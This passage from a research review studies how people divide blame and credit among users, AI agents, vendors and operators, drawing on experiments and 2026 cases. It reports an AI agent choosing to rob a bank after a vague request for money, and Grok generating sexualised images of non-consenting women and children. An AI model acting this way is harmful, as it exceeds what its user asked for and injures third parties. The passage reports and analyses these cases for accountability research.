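| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Blame, personalised model | +13.2 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

The standard model significantly reduced Robin's credit in all three countries. Neither model significantly reduced the blame, and both increased it in Britain. The other differences in the table were not significant. A programming error spoiled the versions without AI in Singapore, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one.

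Personalisation recovered much of the lost credit, presumably because Robin had done the work earlier. The engineer who spent months on a restriction is in a similar position, so people who know her story may credit her even though a machine refused the order. Vendors have less reason for encouragement, because onlookers can blame a vendor for carelessness alone when its agent robs a bank, but may credit it for a refusal only if they can see what it gave up.

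Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, so it is unclear who, if anyone, got the missing credit. Participants may have given it to the language model or the company that made it, or they may have thought nobody had earned it.

### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation will produce more and more good results that no human can claim as an achievement. They call this an achievement gap and describe it as the inverse of the gap that arises when a machine causes harm and no one is responsible. Their main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They conclude that AlphaGo's designers were not meaningfully responsible for its particular winning moves because, although the designers built and supervised the program, it learned strategies that surprised them.

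They judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, whether the person caused it by more than luck, how much effort or other commitment the person put in, and whether the person acted voluntarily. No single test is decisive, so someone forced at gunpoint to run a marathon has still achieved something.

By these tests, a fixed rule leaves little or no gap. The vendor's engineers chose to block this kind of theft, and it was no accident that their rule did so. The considered refusal is closer to AlphaGo's case, since the engineers may never have thought about this bank or this sort of request. But AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win and left the moves to the program, while a vendor that trains an agent to refuse harmful orders wants the refusals themselves. If the agent declines a theft that nobody anticipated, its training has worked as the vendor intended.

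Danaher and Nyholm are also concerned with achievement in general, including skill at games, whereas Anderson and colleagues distinguish praise for achievement from moral praise. A vendor that built a technically difficult safeguard only because a customer insisted could deserve admiration for the achievement without deserving moral praise.

Two papers question the original argument. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* objects that it rests on several conceptual ambiguities. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes a weak version, that automation makes some gaps appear, from a strong one, that people lose opportunities for achievement overall. The weak version probably holds for refusals, because some will prevent harm that no identifiable person worked to prevent. The strong version is doubtful because, although a soldier whose job goes to a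 machine loses the chance to refuse a criminal order, the people who decide what the machine will refuse gain a chance to prevent many such crimes at once, usually at less personal risk.

Failing to credit anyone for a refusal is less serious than failing to hold anyone accountable for harm. If nobody gets credit for preventing a bank robbery, the customers still have their money. But vendors and engineers have less reason to invest in good safeguards if nobody notices them.

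### An experiment that would divide the credit

No published experiment appears to have asked people to divide credit for an AI's refusal among the machine, the operator and the vendor. The closest is another of Carro and Lagnado's studies, which adds the developer to the bank story and has participants rate the developer, Henry and the AI. But the bank still loses its money in that study, and participants rate blame rather than credit.

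An experiment could keep their story but have the agent refuse. Half the participants would read that a fixed rule stopped the agent, and half that it considered the order and declined. Within each half, some would read that the restriction or training cost the vendor nothing, and others that it cost the vendor a large contract. Everyone would rate from 0 to 100 how much credit the machine, the vendor and the operator each deserve, or answer that a party is not the kind of thing that can deserve credit. Another version would have a human employee refuse the same order, to measure how much credit a person gets for refusing to rob a bank.

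Carro and Lagnado found that adding the developer to the list of parties slightly lowered the ratings of both Henry and the AI, even though participants rated each party separately. Some participants should therefore rate the AI without seeing its developer listed. If the AI gets much more credit in that group, people were probably giving it credit they would otherwise have given the developer.

Researchers could also check whether people who think a machine can do wrong think it can do good too. They could use the measure from *The AI Double Standard* (2024), in which participants rate either a chatbot or a human assistant on six statements about moral conduct and six about immoral conduct.

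With about 175 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.3 between any two groups. Testing whether the lost contract matters more under a fixed rule than under a considered refusal would take about twice as many people per group, if that interaction were the same size. The research on praise predicts that the lost contract will raise the vendor's credit under both designs, and that the machine will get more credit for a considered refusal than for following a rule. If the machine gets just as much credit for following a rule, people are probably rewarding it for the result and giving little weight to how it decided.

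## What raises or lowers the shares of operators and vendors

In the earlier studies, participants could blame only Henry or his AI for the bank robbery. After a real robbery, people would also ask about the company that built the system and anyone who should have been watching it. How much blame those parties receive depends partly on what happened before anyone gave an order, such as what the vendor found when it tested the product.

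### A vendor that ignored a warning or tested too little

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, and 159 people rated all three parties separately. In one version, Henry explicitly orders the AI to infiltrate the bank. The developer knew from its tests that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other version, Henry asks only for quick money and then goes grocery shopping. In this version, the developer had done too little security testing, and experts said proper tests could have revealed the problem.

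| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Henry | AI | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit order, vendor ignored a warning** | | | |
| Blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Foresight | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| **Vague request, vendor tested too little** | | | |
| Blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Foresight | 25 | 61 | 62 |

Participants blamed the vendor about equally in the two versions, although they thought the vendor that ignored a warning had foreseen the loss much better. A company therefore seems to avoid little blame by not finding out what its product can do. This fits the Path Model, since a company that could have run the tests had the capacity to foresee the harm, even if it never ran them.

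This comparison does not isolate the effect of the vendor's conduct, because Henry's order changed too. Henry's malice may have made the vendor look better by contrast. If so, people would give a vendor that ignored a warning more than 78 when its user meant no harm.

When the request was vague, participants blamed the vendor significantly more than the AI, even though the AI had chosen and carried out the crime.

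Carro and Lagnado also compared these ratings with those from their second study, which had no vendor. When Henry ordered the hack, his blame was 87 without the vendor and 88 with it, and the AI's was 47 without and 49 with. When he asked only for money, his blame was 50 without the vendor and 36 with it. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, but this drop was not significant. They conclude that adding another human party changes how people judge the humans but not how they judge the AI.

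That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Henry's drop in blame only just reached significance (p = 0.044, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and a direct test found no significant difference between his drop and the AI's. The newer story also left out Henry's plan to spend the money on a political campaign, so the first study, which mentioned neither the campaign nor a vendor, is a better baseline. From Henry's rating of 45 in that study, his blame dropped only nine points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The result for the explicit order is more convincing, as people blamed a man who ordered a robbery no less when the vendor was reckless.

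Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party. When Henry ordered the hack, adding the vendor to the story raised the estimated chance of a loss without him from 24 to 59 out of 100, perhaps because participants assumed another criminal would eventually have used such a dangerous product. They still blamed Henry just as much. One legal test that mock jurors learn is whether the harm would have happened anyway, so a malicious user might fare better under that test than in public opinion.

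### Describing the machine as one thing or two

Blame also depends on how someone describes the system. In a fifth study, with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado told the same bank story without a vendor and divided the AI into two parts. A language model interprets Henry's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" logs in and moves the money.

| Average blame, from 0 to 100 | Henry | Whole AI | Language model | Acting tool |
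|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit order, one system | 87 | 47 | | |
| Explicit order, two parts | 93 | | 48 | 50 |
| Vague request, one system | 50 | 74 | | |
| Vague request, two parts | 28 | | 70 | 79 |

Dividing the machine made no significant difference when Henry had ordered the crime, but his blame fell by 22 points when he had asked only for money. If the drop is measured from the first study's 45 instead, it is 17 points, which is still probably too large to be chance.

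Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parties and so left less for Henry. But each of the machine's two parts received about as much blame as the whole machine had. The extra detail may instead have lowered Henry's share, because participants learned step by step how the language model turned a harmless request into a plan for a hack, which makes his contribution look small. Researchers could test the two explanations by describing the same steps without dividing the machine.

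If the detail matters, a vendor that publishes a thorough account of how its agent went wrong may clear an innocent user. The same account might also increase the blame on the vendor, since someone had to connect a planner to a tool that can move money. Participants in this study had no way to say whether they blamed the vendor more.

Changing a few words in a description of AI has much less effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most of them read several pages about language models or about systems that recommend films and products. Some read a version that described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", while others read a version with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants considered short scenarios in which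 AI use led to harm, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most responsible (1) to least (3).

Before reading, the average rank was about 1.8 for the user, 2.0 for the developer or deployer and 2.2 for the AI. Random rankings would have averaged 2.0 for each party, so people leaned towards holding users responsible but did not agree on it. The human-like wording made no detectable difference. For each party, the results were six to seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had a meaningful one. After a separate group of 97 people read alarming articles about AI catastrophes, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society but ranked users and developers about the same as before.

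The stories limit what the survey can show about harmful orders. In most of them, the AI makes a mistake, such as giving a restaurant's customers the wrong opening hours. Only one of the six stories in the first set involves someone deliberately using AI to cause serious harm, by running a misinformation campaign, and Hou and colleagues report only averages across all six. The categories also overlap. A restaurant that puts a chatbot on its website is both its user and its deployer, so participants who blamed the restaurant could have assigned that blame to either category.

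The survey does not contradict Joo's finding that people blame an AI more when it has a name, an age and hobbies. Joo gave a personality to the AI that caused the harm, whereas Hou and colleagues changed the verbs in general articles and then asked about other systems.

The role a vendor gives its product may also affect how much blame operators accept. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, had 31 people play an air-traffic game with an AI teammate that looked like either a machine or a soldier and ranked below, level with or above the player. Players accepted more of the blame for failures when the teammate looked human and ranked below them. Vendors often market their agents as assistants, a junior role. But the sample was small, and players were judging themselves, so onlookers might assign blame differently.

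### Unfair decisions and harmful results

The bank loses the same amount of money in every version of Carro and Lagnado's story, so the story cannot show whether worse damage raises blame for the vendor or the operator. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) varied the damage in stories set in hospitals, across three studies with 1,153 American participants in total. Nobody in those stories gave a harmful order.

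In the first study, a technology firm uses an AI to choose new staff, and it rejects an applicant, Taylor. In the second, a hospital uses an AI to assess emergency patients. Taylor arrives with symptoms of a heart attack, and the AI classes her as non-critical. After eight hours, she either sees a doctor and gets medication or has a heart attack and dies. The third study repeats the hospital story with some changes, including versions about kidney failure and racial discrimination. In every study, the AI gives either no reason, an acceptable reason or a discriminatory one, such as that Taylor is a woman. Lima and colleagues call the firm and the hospital "users", but both are operators because they run the system.

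| Share of the variation in blame explained | AI | Vendor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given, hiring study | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Reason given, first hospital study | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Reason given, second hospital study | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Whether Taylor died, first hospital study | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Whether Taylor died, second hospital study | 4% | 3% | 8% |

Blame for the vendor depended mostly on whether the decision was unfair, and blame for the hospital mostly on whether Taylor died after being left in the waiting room for eight hours with heart-attack symptoms. Lima and colleagues think this is because the vendor controls how the system reaches its decisions, while the hospital controls whether to use it and what happens to the patients it ranks low. The pattern is only a tendency, since unfairness also noticeably raised the operator's blame in the hiring study.

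The third study also tested an excuse that vendors might use, by telling some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This did not significantly change how they assigned blame, but it also barely changed how independent of its developer they thought the AI was. The experiment therefore does not show how people would assign blame if they believed the AI had taught itself.

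In explaining their ratings, participants who pointed to the machine's own role blamed the AI about 1.8 points more on a seven-point scale. They also blamed its developer 0.3 points more, so they were not using the AI as a scapegoat for the developer. About one in six explanations rejected the idea of blaming a machine. Participants who gave these explanations blamed the AI much less, but they did not blame the developer more. Those who mentioned the AI's programming blamed the developer about half a point more. Rejecting the idea of blaming a machine therefore does not seem to be enough to turn people's attention to the developer. They also seem to need to think about who made the machine behave as it did.

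### Work that a company hands to a machine

People may assign an operator more of the responsibility for a machine's conduct than for an employee's. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave nearly 6,000 Americans stories in which either a person or an AI does the same thing. In six of the stories, an organisation commissions creative work that turns out badly. In one, a fashion company asks for an advertisement about addiction to clothes, and the result shocks the public. Participants said whether the company or the marketer it had hired was more responsible, and which should respond to the public. In all six stories, participants placed more of the responsibility on the organisation when an AI had done the work.

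Hidalgo and colleagues point out that managers delegate work partly to pass on responsibility for it. If an employee's advertisement causes an outcry, the managers can blame the employee, but an AI gives them much less protection. Cautious managers may therefore prefer to hire a person.

The question had only two answers, which makes the result harder to interpret. Someone who thinks an AI cannot be responsible for anything has to choose the company, even if the company's conduct seems no worse than before. Separate ratings would show whether people blame the company more. The stories also concern the company that used the AI, and Hidalgo and colleagues did not ask about the vendor that built it.

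Henry received only moderate blame when his AI came up with a crime, so delegating to a machine does not always make the person in charge the main target. The fashion company presumably saw the advertisement before the public did and could have rejected it, whereas Henry learned what his AI had done only afterwards. If having the chance to say no increases blame, giving people the power to overrule a machine will lead to more blame when they fail to use it.

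### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, even though he or she had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the operator damages his or her reputation and protects that of the technology.

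In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a car shared by a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine, but when a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

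An earlier version of the research, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), included cars with two human drivers and cars with two machine drivers. When both drivers failed to intervene, participants blamed them about equally. Being the primary or secondary driver therefore does not explain why the human received more blame in cars with one human and one machine driver. People seem to blame a machine less when a human driver in the same car has also failed.

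This supports only part of Elish's idea, because the human driver had made a real mistake, whereas a crumple zone is someone who could hardly have done better. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues studied a closer case in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Partly automated cars often require the driver to take over the moment the automation fails, which is hard after a long stretch with nothing to do. Beckers and colleagues found that people blame these drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

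Operators may get more blame even if they make no mistake. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake just because the human could have taken control. *The Illusion of Control*, a summary by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), describes one of their surveys, in which 454 Americans read about a self-driving car that injured a child. Some of the cars had a manual mode. When the car had one, participants saw the human as more of a cause and thought more about what he or she could have done differently.

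A vendor could exploit this by adding a stop button that nobody can realistically press in time. People would then tend to blame the operator more, even though the operator would have gained no real control.

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study suggests that this tactic has limits when the vendor has been careless too. In the story, the vendor said that users should supervise the AI continuously and might have caught the robbery in time. Henry had the kind of responsibility that makes a person a crumple zone, and he neglected it by going out for groceries. Participants still gave him only 36 for blame, compared with 82 for the vendor. Perhaps they thought it unreasonable to expect a man to watch a computer program all afternoon, or perhaps the vendor's poor testing mattered more. No version of the story had Henry stay at home, so the study does not show how much the trip added to his blame.

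### When people blame the machine more

Other research on cars seems to point the opposite way. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers across a range of situations. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues) found the same among 2,647 participants when the story left out the details of the accident. When Hidalgo and colleagues described accidents that began with something outside the driver's control, such as a falling tree, participants judged a human driver more kindly than a driverless car and were more likely to say they would have done the same as the human. Gall and Stanton cite a study in which people blamed both the automation and its designers more for a crash than they blamed a human driver for an equally severe one.

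The studies disagree mostly because they compare different things. Franklin and colleagues compared a car that drives itself with a car that a human drives, so each story had one driver. Awad and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same car. Someone can judge a machine harshly when it drives alone and still think that a human who was in the car and also failed should have known better. Crumple zones are therefore most likely where a vendor keeps a person nominally in charge, since a car without a steering wheel has no human driver to blame.

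Franklin and colleagues also found that people assign more blame for mistakes in simple situations than for mistakes in new or complicated ones. An order to rob a named bank is simple, so by analogy people should assign especially high blame to a system that obeys it and to a vendor that never taught the system to refuse. They should assign less if the user disguised the robbery as a security test. Stojilović and colleagues found that intention and the effort a party made to prevent an accident were both important influences on blame. If this also applies to vendors, a company that trained its agent to refuse robberies should receive much less blame when a clever disguise fools the agent than a company that never attempted such training.

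### A malicious user and a careless vendor

In the first version of Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, Henry orders a bank robbery and the vendor has released the AI despite a warning. Participants rated Henry's blame at 88, the vendor's at 78 and the AI's at 49. The difference between Henry and the vendor is significant but surprisingly small, given that Henry wanted to rob a bank and the vendor only wanted to sell its product sooner. The vendor's blame rests on what it knew, since participants thought it had foreseen the loss better than Henry had, and it could have held the product back.

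If participants had divided 100 points in the same proportions, Henry would have received 41, the vendor 36 and the AI 23. In the earlier study without a vendor, Henry would have received 65. His share is 24 points lower, although his rating did not fall. A lawyer who draws attention to the vendor's negligence could therefore save Henry money if the court divides one sum, but would not improve his reputation.

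When the story changed one fact at a time, the wording of Henry's order had by far the largest effect on his blame. He received 37 points less blame for making a vague request than for asking for the crime when the story had only him and the AI, about 50 points less in the versions with a vendor, and 65 points less when the story divided the AI into two parts. A detailed account of the machine or evidence against the vendor can reduce his blame only if he did not ask for the crime.

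The vendor's blame depends mainly on whether it did its job. If its tests had been thorough and had found nothing, and the AI normally refused such orders, the vendor would have had little reason to foresee the robbery and would have tried seriously to prevent it. Its blame should then be far below 78, although no study has measured it. Henry's should stay at about 88, since he wanted the robbery just as much.

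Suppose Henry gives the order at work, and his manager receives an alert with a button that stops the transfer. She is in a meeting and sees it ten minutes too late. The research on manual modes suggests that people will blame her more than if she had never had the button. In Lima and colleagues' hospital studies, the damage mattered more for operators than for vendors, so her firm may also receive more blame if the stolen money was a hospital's payroll and patients suffered as a result. Neither the button nor the harm to patients makes the vendor's decision to ignore a warning look better.

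Carro and Lagnado did not test the most worrying combination for accountability, in which Henry asks only for quick money, the vendor has tested its product properly, and the AI robs the bank anyway. Henry's blame would probably be 50 or less, as it was when the story had no vendor, and the vendor would have a good defence. The AI would still receive about 74, so the party with the most blame would be the only one that cannot pay the bank back.

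## Judgments of real cases

In real cases, the companies and officials who know most about an incident often have something to lose by explaining it. Three public cases from early 2026 resemble parts of the experiments. A chatbot made sexualised images of people who had not consented, an AI company refused to let the American military use its models without limits, and a missile hit a school during a bombing campaign planned with the help of AI. Pollsters covering the first two cases mostly asked what the law should allow or whose side people took, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people divide responsibility.

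### Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, which makes Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. According to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than 3 million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. The group extrapolated from a random sample that contained 101 sexualised images of children. It also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, so its total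 is not a count of illegal images.

The users gave the orders, X was the operator, and xAI was the vendor. Many of the requests were as explicit as Henry's order to infiltrate the bank. If people judged this case the way Carro and Lagnado's participants judged that order and a vendor that had ignored a warning, they would blame the users and Musk's companies heavily and the chatbot much less.

X and xAI blamed the users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's safety team, in the first official response, threatened users who prompted Grok for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with suspension and possible legal consequences. The team did not apologise for what Grok could do. Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as quoted in Newswav's *'Abusive'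 AI undressing trend is taking over X*. xAI's terms of service, quoted in AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026), already said that users "own and are responsible for" what the system produces. This term may help xAI in a dispute with a user, but the women in the photographs never agreed to it.

Some of Grok's defenders on X compared it to a pen, which doesn't decide what its owner writes. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* argues that a pen does only what the hand makes it do, whereas an image generator can give different results for the same prompt. In August 2025, for example, Grok generated nude images of Taylor Swift that nobody had requested. This argument works for accidents of that kind, but it is less useful when a user asked for an image of a stranger in a transparent bikini and got one.

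A better objection to comparing Grok to a pen is that Grok could refuse requests. YouGov reports that it had safeguards against nude and sexually explicit images, so users were getting pictures of women in bikinis and lingerie instead. xAI had thus decided that Grok should refuse some requests to undress people, but had not made the safeguards strict enough to stop the rest. Under the Path Model, this is evidence that xAI had the capacity to prevent harm. The images also appeared publicly on X, so the companies could see what was happening. Fortune (2026) found that Grok was still accepting such requests on 6 January, more than a week after the surge began.

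Ofcom (2026), which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting British users. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its legal duties. The Act gives Ofcom power over online services, so X was the party it could investigate, and its decision to do so does not imply that X was guiltier than the people who typed the requests.

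British opinion was strongly against AI "undressing" tools. In a YouGov poll described by Futurism, 87% of respondents thought AI systems like Grok should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of real adults. *X 'acting to comply with UK law' after outcry over sexualised images* cites another poll, in which 58% of Britons thought X should be banned in the country if it failed to crack down on non-consensual images. On 13 January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,357 adults in Great Britain whether it should be illegal for AI companies to supply tools "designed to create intimate images of people ...".

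None of these polls asked people to divide responsibility among the users, Grok, X and xAI, so they do not show whom people blamed most. Someone who wants the tools banned may still think that the person who typed the request deserves most of the blame, and want the ban because one company is easier to control than thousands of anonymous users. The polls do show that the public still wanted the tool restricted despite X's attempt to put the responsibility on users.

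Grok also has a poor reputation in Britain. It scores −17.8 on YouGov's overall measure of brand health, which runs from −100 to +100, against an industry average of −2.9. YouGov suggests that Musk, the controversies or both could be responsible. X was unpopular too, with 65% of Britons viewing it negatively and 12% positively. Some of the people angry about the images were probably already angry with Musk.

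### A vendor that would not permit some uses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) reported that it was worth up to $200 million. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the department was pressing four leading AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

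A day before the department's deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*. The Trump administration then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security, and Anthropic sued in March.

Anthropic's refusal differs from a model's refusal of a single order. The company set its limits for a whole class of uses, before anyone had named a target or a person to watch. A model has to judge one request, often with little context, and it may misread a legitimate one. If a supplier turns down a contract term, the customer can look for another supplier, but if a model refuses in the middle of an operation, the people relying on it may have no time to find a replacement. Claude might also carry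 out a request that Anthropic's terms forbid, or refuse one that they permit.

The company also had people who made the decision, could explain it and stood to lose money from it, which may earn the company credit that a model would not get.

A soldier must refuse a manifestly criminal order, but the department was asking only for lawful uses, so the law of unlawful orders does not settle this dispute either. Anthropic was claiming a right to rule out some uses that the government considered legal, much as a contractor might turn down part of a job. People who sided with the department could still want a machine to refuse an order to commit a war crime.

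Reactions in the technology industry were mixed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the investor Keith Rabois supported the military's decision, while hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter backing Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he had been negotiating with the Pentagon himself. Anthropic's investors were divided, though many backed the company (Fortune, 2026). All these people had a commercial or professional interest in the outcome, so polls are a better guide to public opinion.

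Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults in late February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The polling company Change Research asked voters which side they took, in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) commissioned an online poll of 1,251 likely voters, conducted from 6 to 8 March.

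| Percentage who took each position | Poll | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | ITIF | 79 | 81 | – | 81 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used | ITIF | 53 | 58 | – | 43 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (asked of those aware of the dispute) | ITIF | 50 | 57 | – | 39 |
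| Sides with Anthropic rather than the defence secretary | Change Research | 47 | 78 | 60 | 14 |
| The government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations | Demand Progress | 53 | – | 62 | – |

More Americans supported Anthropic's position than opposed it, but supporters were rarely a large majority. In the Morning Consult survey, 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access, and 35% of those who knew about the dispute called the penalty necessary for national security. In the Change Research poll, 31% sided with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and 21% were unsure.

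The gap between the parties depended on the question. Democrats and Republicans agreed that a human should decide whether to kill. They were 15 points apart on whether companies should be allowed to restrict their technology, 18 points apart on the penalty, and 64 points apart when they had to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth. Change Research describes support for Anthropic as holding "across party lines", which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 14% among Republicans.

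Naming Hegseth probably explains much of the difference. A Republican who dislikes autonomous weapons may still not want to side with a company against a Republican administration. The description of the dispute may also have made everyone else more sympathetic to Anthropic, since it presented the company's rules as a way to prevent misuse and Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defence "without conditions".

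Even within one survey, a small change in the question affected support for the companies. According to ITIF, when Morning Consult asked about companies limiting the use of their products against the government's wishes, 65% of Republicans were in favour. Only 43% favoured the companies when the alternative was full military access "to ensure national security". Among Democrats, support was 73% on the first question and 58% on the second.

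These polls measure agreement with Anthropic, not credit. A person can think that the government had no right to punish the company and also that the company was protecting its image. The polls also don't show whether the penalty made people admire Anthropic more, as the research on sacrifice suggests it would. Morning Consult ran its poll before the deadline and Demand Progress ran its poll afterwards, but they asked different groups different questions, so comparing the results can't show whether admiration grew.

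### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

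The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. An unnamed official also told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault.

The explanation for the strike comes mostly from officials who have described the unpublished findings to reporters. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of their account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. For years, satellite images had shown separating walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed, but the main targeting database did not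 change. The Decoder relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times. In that account, investigators found that commanders' systems did not share information and that one analyst's note about the site went unread.

The role of AI is less certain. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledged relying on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Claude worked with Maven, but accounts of what it did conflict. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News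 that Claude had not drawn up target lists. None of these accounts establishes that Claude or Maven proposed the school as a target.

According to the officials, the people who approved the Minab strike thought they were attacking a military site, and the software gave them information or recommendations, so this is not a known case of a machine obeying an unlawful order. The strike may still have been a war crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* lists the attack on the school among the strikes at issue. The finding concerns a state's conduct and does not make the software a party to the crime.

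### Who blamed whom for Minab

President Trump at first tried to blame Iran, according to Gizmodo. He later said the strike was not done "on purpose" and referred questions to Hegseth, according to Amnesty International USA. Hegseth told an interviewer in March that the military was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Four months after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he releases the investigation.

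Less prominent officials were more willing to explain what had gone wrong. In March, some told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and attributed it to an ordinary human mistake. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, and noted that critics had been eager to blame AI. In September, officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg gave AI a larger part, listing heavy reliance on it as one of the failures, along with compressed timelines and the outdated intelligence. The two accounts are compatible, because software that works as designed will still pass on an error in its data, and will do so faster than people would.

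Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" in a June interview described by The Next Web (2026). He did not know what part Claude had played, because Anthropic had no access to that information. But he maintained that the use of Claude had not violated the company's policies, and said he thought a human had made the final decision.

Amodei's two claims are hard to reconcile, because if Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, it had to rely on the military's word that a human had really decided. In Carro and Lagnado's study, a vendor that failed to find out what its product could do received about as much blame as one that knew. Anthropic's position is more defensible than that vendor's, because the military controlled the information. But a company that offers human control as a safeguard has some reason to ask for evidence that the control works.

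Human approval may also mean little if the person approving a target has no time to check it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence behind a target. The officer who approved the strike on Minab could have become a moral crumple zone if he or she had only moments to decide and saw a record that listed the site as a military base. The Pentagon has not published who approved the target or how long the review took, so it is unknown whether this happened.

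"Human error" is also too broad to settle who is responsible. It could mean a mistake by that officer, by whoever failed to update the database, or by the commanders who decided to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. The commanders had the most control over how much checking was possible. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places responsibility on the institution and discusses Minab alongside two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. The 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

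Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. In his view, they are partly responsible when vendors leave those features out.

The emphasis on human error resembles the finding by Awad and colleagues that people blame a machine less when a human in the same car has also made a mistake. But it comes from officials, executives and legal scholars, several of whom had a reputation or a contract to protect, so their statements cannot show whom ordinary people blame for Minab.

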